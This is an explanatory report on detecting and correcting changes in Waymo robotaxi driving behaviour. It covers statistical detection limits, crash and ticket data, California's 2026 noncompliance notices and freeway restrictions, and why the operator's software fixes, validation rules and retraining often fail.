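An event that occurs once per million miles should occur about 10 times in 10 million miles. If a new release doubles the rate, it should occur about 20 times. At the old rate, 20 or more events would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so a count that high is strong evidence that the rate has changed.

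A count below 20 is not strong evidence that nothing changed, because even if the rate has doubled, the count reaches 20 only about 53% of the time. The operator needs about 23 million miles to detect a doubling 90% of the time with about the same risk of a false alarm.

Rarer events need proportionally more driving. The table uses the 4 million driverless miles a week that Waymo's fleet was covering in March 2026.

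| Rate before the release | Miles for 10 expected events | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 million | Under 2 days |
| 1 per million miles | 10 million | 2.5 weeks |
| 1 per 10 million miles | 100 million | 25 weeks |

In 25 weeks the operator will probably have sent out further releases, and the count will mix them together.

The 0.3% figure also holds only if the operator knows the old rate exactly. If the operator has only the 10 events from the previous release's 10 million miles to go on, chance alone would put at least 20 of the 30 events in the new release about 5% of the time. An operator that checked 100 unrelated behaviours after each release, each with a 0.3% risk of a false alarm, would get at least one false alarm more than a quarter of the time.

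Changes confined to rare settings are even harder to detect. Suppose an event happens once per million miles everywhere, and a release makes it ten times as common in construction zones, which account for 1% of the fleet's driving. Over 10 million miles, the expected total rises from 10 to 10.9, too small a change to distinguish from chance. In construction zones alone, the expected number rises from 0.1 to 1. Two or more events there would be strong evidence of a change, because at the old rate that would happen only about 0.5% of the time. But even at the new rate, it would happen only about a quarter of the time.

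For this calculation, the operator also needs to know how many miles its cars drove in construction zones. A car that fails to recognise a zone may not log it as one, so the worst failures could be missing from both the event count and the mileage.

Events are also not always independent. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026 after three of its cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Counting that as three separate events would overstate the evidence for a general change, since one unusual layout may have caused all three errors.

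Everyday driving habits are much easier to measure. If start delays typically vary by about a second, then with 1,000 starts from each release, the difference between the two averages would have an uncertainty of about 0.045 seconds, so a change of 0.2 seconds would be clear. Given enough time, a researcher with a list of release dates and a camera at a few busy junctions could record that many starts.

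### Outside detectors

Most evidence from outside the companies consists of counts, which rise as the fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. But the newspaper's own analysis, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes, which means that many of them reflect other people's driving.

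Parking ticket counts alone also can't show whether driving behaviour has changed. According to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), Waymo's cars received 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July. The sevenfold rise in 2025 might reflect a change in where the cars stop, more cars making more pick-ups, or stricter enforcement. Dividing the tickets by the number of pick-ups would control for the simplest explanation, the growth in pick-ups.

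Residents notice driving behaviour that no official record includes. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, one Austin resident estimates that the cars have become "15% more aggressive", and another says that they run stop signs all the time on the city's east side. These posts can help researchers decide what to measure and where, but people who think they have seen a change are more likely to post.

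In June 2026 CNN published an analysis of hundreds of alleged incidents involving Waymo cars, drawn from government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos (SFist, 2026). In some, cars came within inches of pedestrians who were crossing lawfully (Scripps News, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo replied that the incidents were largely isolated. The analysis shows that the fleet does these things, but without mileage data it cannot show whether they are becoming more common.

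Austin's school bus cameras are a better way to detect changes than complaints, because they don't depend on anyone deciding to complain. If the school district also counted the Waymos that stopped for its buses, it could calculate how often Waymos fail to stop.

Companies must also report hard braking to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) when a car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The rule covers only testing on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, so it leaves out Waymo's commercial service and slower city streets. These reports would also be a poor measure of assertiveness, because a car that pushes into a gap mostly makes other drivers brake.

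### California's notices to driverless cars

When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, they had no way to cite it. California's Assembly Bill 1777 created one, the *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*, which police have been able to issue since 1 July 2026. A DMV spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the notice goes to the manufacturer because the company is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour.

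California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out how officers and manufacturers report alleged violations by self-driving cars. An officer who sees an alleged violation can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends the notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer considered the driving dangerous. A manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit or have it restricted.

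The DMV can then ask for video and for records of the car's speed, acceleration, braking, steering and distance from anything in its path. This data is enough to establish what the car did but not why, since it doesn't include what the software predicted or which trajectories it considered.

The notices are an imperfect way to detect changes in driving behaviour. The DMV depends on companies to forward notices about their own cars. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that police need not send the department a copy and that it is unclear how the DMV would learn of a missing notice. The law also sets no penalties for a notice. The number of notices will depend on how many officers are watching and how interested they are. A car that starts quickly at a green light or takes a short gap may also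 have broken no law.

Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that the notices are mainly meant to create an official record. He said the DMV would consider the accumulated notices when deciding whether a company keeps its permit.

Five months after the notices began, the DMV does not appear to have published a count of them, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work. CBS News reports that the DMV imposed the November freeway restriction because of incidents in construction zones and around highway patrol cars, and its report does not mention notices. The restriction at least shows that California can act on dangerous driving before anyone is hurt. Waymo says its recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

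### The crash record

Crashes are the best-documented part of Waymo's driving. Companies must report them to NHTSA, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. For injury crashes, it raises the human estimate because people fail to report about a third of these crashes to the police.

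| Waymo's cumulative record | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes | Crashes that set off an airbag | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2025 | 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| To March 2026 | Over 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| To June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers counted only the crashes in federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06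 for people. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco.

The comparison is imperfect. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of those involving human drivers, and that nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven without passengers. But Waymo's safety advantage is large and appeared under two different methods.

The IIHS study cannot show whether the change in style made the cars safer or more dangerous, because it covers 2021 to 2024 and the San Francisco reports began in 2025. Waymo's figures include the later period, but they are cumulative, so years of earlier driving dilute any recent change. If the rate of injury crashes had risen by 25% after the first 170 million miles, the headline figure would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%.

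Researchers can download Waymo's list of crashes and separate the recent ones, but this leaves few crashes to count. If bolder merging caused harm, it would probably show up in sideways collisions between vehicles. Waymo's cars had 12 such collisions involving an injury in 271 million miles. At that rate, the fleet would have to drive about 226 million miles to reach 10 expected collisions, which would take more than a year at 4 million miles a week. The fleet had about three serious-injury crashes of any type over the same distance, so reaching 10 expected crashes of that severity would take more than four years.

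Crash totals can also stay level while the driving changes. Nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars were front-to-rear collisions. If a more assertive style led fewer drivers to hit a hesitating Waymo from behind but more to clip one as it merged, the overall crash rate might not change. Most rolling starts and short gaps end without contact, so they do not appear in crash data.

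The crash reports offer some reassurance about the recent period. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, after the first accounts of bolder driving, and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. If the bolder style had been causing many serious crashes, the review should have found more that were the Waymo's fault.

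## How operators correct driving behaviour, and why fixes fail

An operator that finds an unwanted habit in its fleet can often act the same day, but the fastest corrections don't remove the cause. Suppose Waymo wanted to stop its cars from starting to move before a pedestrian has left the crosswalk. It could use any of six tools, listed here roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Tool | What it alters | How engineers can test it | What it can break |
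|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Where or when the cars drive | Check that routes avoid the listed crosswalks | Trips get longer, and other crosswalks get more traffic |
| Hotfix | One setting or piece of code | Replay known early starts and a standard set of other scenes | Cars may get stuck at busy crosswalks |
| Rule in the validation layer | Which trajectories the car may carry out | Feed it trajectories that it should accept and reject | Cars stop needlessly if the rule is too broad |
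| Changed training data | The examples the policy copies | Closed-loop simulation, including crosswalks left out of training | Cars hesitate in scenes that resemble the new examples |
| Changed reward weights | How much a second of waiting matters | Closed-loop simulation of every kind of driving | Any manoeuvre that the same weight affects |
| Full retraining | Every weight in the network | All the tests that precede a release | Any existing skill |

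### Restrictions and hotfixes

An operator could bar its cars from the streets around a school at the hours when pupils cross. This wouldn't change the driving policy, so the cars would still start early at every crosswalk the restriction doesn't cover.

Waymo used this tool in April 2026, after an empty car encountered a flooded road. On roads with higher speed limits, its cars might detect standing water and slow down but not stop. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day. NHTSA recorded these steps as an interim remedy while the final one was still in development.

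The interim restriction had taken hours to put in place, but it was not enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. The repair took months. Waymo said it had fixed the problem by October, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

A *hotfix* is a small software change that the operator sends out ahead of the normal release schedule, as Waymo did with its school bus remedy. Suppose that a line of hand-written code lets the car go once everyone has walked past its path, and engineers change it so that the whole crosswalk must be empty. Suppose also that people take 10 seconds to cross, all from the same side, and pass the car's path after 5. If they arrive at random, the car's average wait from the moment one of them steps off the kerb is

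$$\frac{e^{\lambda T}-1}{\lambda}$$

where λ is the number of people arriving per second and *T* is how long each one blocks the car, which the hotfix raises from 5 seconds to 10.

| Pedestrians arriving | Average wait before the hotfix | Average wait after it |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 seconds | 6 seconds | 17 seconds |
| One every 5 seconds | 9 seconds | 32 seconds |
| One every 3 seconds | 13 seconds | 81 seconds |

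The change adds about ten seconds on a quiet street but more than a minute at a busy crosswalk, where drivers behind may start to pull around the car. Engineers could miss this if they tested the hotfix only on the early starts they knew about and those had mostly happened on quiet streets.

If a learned network controls when the car moves off, engineers can't correct the habit by editing a line of code. The quickest option is to check the network's output before the car acts on it.

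### The validation layer

Waymo's onboard validation layer can reject trajectories that break physical limits or traffic laws, or that risk a collision. Waymo says the layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it may be partly learned. If so, it can have unexpected faults of its own.

Engineers could add a rule that rejects any trajectory entering a crosswalk while someone is on it. The rule would keep working across releases, regardless of how each new policy had learned to drive.

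But the layer can reject a trajectory only if it detects the hazard and has a constraint that covers it. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, a trajectory through the crosswalk breaks no rule that the layer can apply. The layer's perception also depends partly on the Driver's. In Waymo's published design, the foundation model that generates the trajectories also produces the signals for validating them. If that model misclassifies a person in a wheelchair as a street sign, the Driver may generate a trajectory that endangers them and the layer may accept it. Waymo has not published how much of the layer's perception is independent of that model.

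A crash on 8 May 2026 involved something similar. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection ahead looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a summary of the recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that Waymo found its software did not fully maintain an officer's command while something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo has not said what the validation layer did. A rule requiring cars to obey officers would have helped only if the software had kept the order in memory.

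Waymo knows of no other crash with this cause. It began updating the cars in mid-September (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*) and finished on 6 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The correction therefore took about six months. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, after finishing the update.

A validation layer also can't change what the Driver has learned. If the policy has learned to start early, it will keep proposing early starts, and any gap in the rule will let one through. When the layer rejects every proposal, the car needs a fallback, such as staying still, which is safe at a crosswalk but may be dangerous on a freeway.

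### Waymo's outer learning loop

To stop the Driver from proposing early starts at all, engineers have to change what it learns. Waymo has an "outer learning loop" for this, which begins with real driving. For the crosswalk habit, it would work like this:

1. **Flag an event.** The Critic goes through the fleet's logs and flags a car that moved off while a person was still crossing.
2. **Generate a better alternative.** Waymo produces a new trajectory for the same scene, in which the car waits until the person reaches the kerb.
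3. **Retrain.** The new trajectory joins the Driver's training data, along with corrections for similar events.
4. **Test in simulation.** The retrained Driver goes through many scenes in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
5. **Review.** Waymo's safety staff combine the test results with their own judgement and decide whether the release poses an unreasonable risk.
6. **Deploy.** The new release goes out to the cars, whose logs supply the next round of events.

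The Critic both finds faults and checks the corrections, so a blind spot in it affects both steps. Suppose it flags an early start only if the person is within 2 metres of the car. Training on those flags could produce a Driver that waits only until the person is 2.1 metres away, and the same Critic would pass it. Engineers could catch this by also measuring something the Critic does not score, such as how far across the road the person is when the car starts.

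The number of corrected examples matters as well. Suppose the training data has 100,000 clips of cars at occupied crosswalks, and the car starts early in 90% of them. Adding 1,000 corrected clips lowers that share only to 89%, and a policy that always picks the most likely action would not change. Waiting would become the most likely action only if each corrected clip counted more than 80 times as much as an ordinary one. That weighting would also amplify anything else the corrected clips have in common. If most of them came from rainy evenings, for example, the cars might learn to hesitate whenever it rains in the evening.

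Operators can test the new Driver more fairly by setting aside some of the flagged crosswalks before training, then checking whether the cars also wait there. Testing it on the same events it trained on would show little, because it may have learned those scenes individually.

### Changing the reward or retraining everything

Raising the reward's penalty for entering an occupied crosswalk would affect far more than early starts. Suppose starting early avoids a 2-point penalty for waiting but incurs a 1-point penalty for entering the crosswalk, so the car starts early under the best policy. If engineers raise the crosswalk penalty to 3 points, the best policy is to wait.

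The car then comes to a person standing on the kerb. It estimates a 40% chance that they will step out, and waiting loses 1 point. Under the old penalty, driving on lost 0.4 points on average, so the car kept going. Driving on now loses 1.2 points on average, so the car stops. The Washington Post columnist who wanted Waymos to stop for him at his crosswalk would probably welcome this, but the cars might also stop for everyone waiting at a bus stop.

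Full retraining makes sense when the fault is in the foundation model, for example if it wrongly predicts how fast older people walk. Waymo would have to retrain that model, then produce a new teacher and student from it. The correction could be lost at any stage. The teacher might wait correctly while the student, which has less capacity for fine detail, still starts moving half a second early.

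A network uses the same weights for many skills, so training it to wait at crosswalks can make it worse at merging. Machine-learning researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Li and colleagues found a mild form of it in their 2025 experiment. Imitating aggressive clips made their policy worse at ordinary driving, but training with rewards did not, which suggests that the training method matters as well as the examples. They wanted to change the policy's style, but repairing a fault carries the same risk.

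One precaution is to mix plenty of ordinary driving into the new training data. Another is to penalise the new policy for departing from the old one in scenes where nothing was wrong:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on corrected scenes} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}) \text{ over ordinary scenes}$$

This works like a human anchor, with the previous release in place of the human model. *D*_KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ sets how strongly the penalty ties the new policy to the old behaviour. The penalty preserves the previous release's faults as well as its skills. If the "ordinary" scenes include early starts that the Critic missed, training will push the new policy to keep making them.

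The 2026 system PaIR-Drive uses a second network to adjust human-like paths. Engineers could similarly correct a car's driving by training only a second network and leaving the original unchanged. This preserves what the original network learned, but the driving can still get worse because the second network changes the path the car follows. PaIR-Drive, for example, made the driving less comfortable.

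### The 2026 freeway incidents

Waymo corrected one kind of behaviour several times in 2026, but it kept recurring. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers April to June, with press accounts of a later filing.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars handle closures |
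| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, then updated the software from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes eight times | Added new limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Entered closed freeway lanes three more times | Added further limits on 10 and 11 November |

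The 13 incidents in April and May led to a June recall of 3,871 vehicles. Waymo attributed them to the software failing to recognise construction zones, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. It did not identify the other hazards or say how many incidents each problem caused. The cause field in the recall filing is blank, as it was in the school bus filing.

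In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade described one such incident during a Waymo ride in May. He said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The car may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have sped up to get away from something else, but a passenger could easily take either for recklessness.

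A hypothetical calculation shows how recognition and priority can combine. A stopped vehicle blocks the car's lane, and staying behind it has an expected penalty of 8 points. The next lane is lined with cones, and the software estimates a 10% chance that it is a construction zone. Driving into a construction zone has a penalty of 50 points, so the expected penalty for entering the lane is 5 points. The car enters because this is lower than the penalty for staying.

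Better recognition would fix this. If the software put the chance at 90%, entering would lose 45 points and the car would stay out. Doubling the penalty to 100 would also work, because entering would lose 10 points even at 10%. But the car would then refuse to go around a stopped vehicle whenever a few stray cones gave even slight reason to avoid the next lane. Video from the street would not show whether poor recognition or a low penalty had caused the original error.

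Waymo's June update addressed both problems. It improved how cars recognised construction zones and gave those zones higher priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one, and improved how they responded to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures better and give remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

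Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before every car had the update. In late July, Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates the first of the autumn incidents to 1 October. In *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), a DMV spokesman says that three Waymos entered a construction zone on 5 November and that the attempt to pass highway patrol cars came the next day. California cited both incidents. The three entries on 9 November appear to be separate, and they happened after Waymo had narrowed where its cars could drive to keep them out of closed lanes.

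On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways, and Waymo stopped offering driverless freeway rides everywhere else the same day. The DMV said the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles for entering closed lanes. The recall covers its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth. By 11 November, Waymo had taken all of the vehicles off freeways as an interim remedy. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed. FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*, from early December, mentions the freeway pause but doesn't mention a return to freeways.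 In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents.

The June update may still have helped, though clearly not enough. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but Waymo added freeway service in Miami and Austin in between. Without freeway mileage for both periods, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate per mile fell.

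The record shows failures of recognition and priority, but not that learned assertiveness caused them. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports of more aggressive driving by Waymo's cars alongside the freeway incidents, but gives no evidence that the two are linked. If anything, the phrase "avoidance of other freeway hazards" describes a car that gave too much weight to one danger and too little to another. The attempt to pass the patrol cars looks more like assertiveness, but a car that mistook them for ordinary slow traffic might have done the same. Waymo could test for a link by replaying the incidents with the software it used before its cars became more assertive, or with the current software set to give less weight to making progress.

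### Why fixes fail

The most basic reason fixes fail is that engineers correct the wrong thing. Suppose cars start early at crosswalks because the prediction model forecasts that people will keep walking at the same speed. Training the driving policy on thousands of examples of waiting might reduce the early starts, but the wrong predictions would still affect right turns and parking lots. Several faults can also produce the same behaviour, as seems likely with the school buses. Correcting one fault makes the behaviour less frequent, and engineers may take that as proof that they have found the cause. Before choosing a tool, they can replay the event, changing one part at a time, and see which change makes the car wait.

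A fix may also cover only the examples that prompted it. The April incidents involved closure signs on ramps in Phoenix, and the May ones involved cones beside a lane in the Bay Area. Waymo's improvements after April may have worked on ramps without helping the cars respond to cones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on 9 November cars again entered construction areas marked with cones, which the June update was supposed to handle.

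Engineers can estimate how much a set of examples leaves out. Suppose they sort 50 early starts by kind, such as a child running, a person with a pram or a group that splits up, and 10 of the kinds appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next early start will be of a new kind is then about 10 in 50, or 20%. A fix that handled every known kind perfectly would still miss about a fifth of future early starts.

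The estimate assumes that events are independent, but Waymo's freeway incidents were not. The 13 in spring fell on only three dates, probably because several cars with the same software met the same closures. Engineers therefore got fewer different examples than 13 independent incidents would have given them. Waymo might also have prevented some of the incidents by acting faster, if it had closed each stretch to the cars behind once the first car entered it.

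A fix can correct one fault and create another. Cars that wait for an empty crosswalk may block the intersection behind them, and cars that slow down for every cone may surprise freeway drivers who see no roadworks. Tests that cover only the original fault will miss the new one. Engineers need to compare the whole range of driving before and after the change, including habits that nobody has complained about.

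Finally, many corrections depend on people and procedures. A list of planned closures becomes inaccurate if a road crew starts early or moves its cones. Remote assistance failed in Austin when an assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals. Waymo has not explained why the limits it set on 6 November failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes three days later. The list of closures may have been incomplete, or the limits may not have covered those stretches of freeway.

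It is also hard to know when a fix has worked well enough to lift a restriction. While Waymo keeps its driverless cars off freeways, the evidence has to come from simulation and from the test drives it is continuing with a specialist behind the wheel. Suppose the cars had entered closed lanes once per million freeway miles. Even if an update changed nothing, they would have a 37% chance of driving the next million miles without entering one. Waymo would need about 3 million miles without an entry to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 6 million to be 95% confident that it had at least halved.
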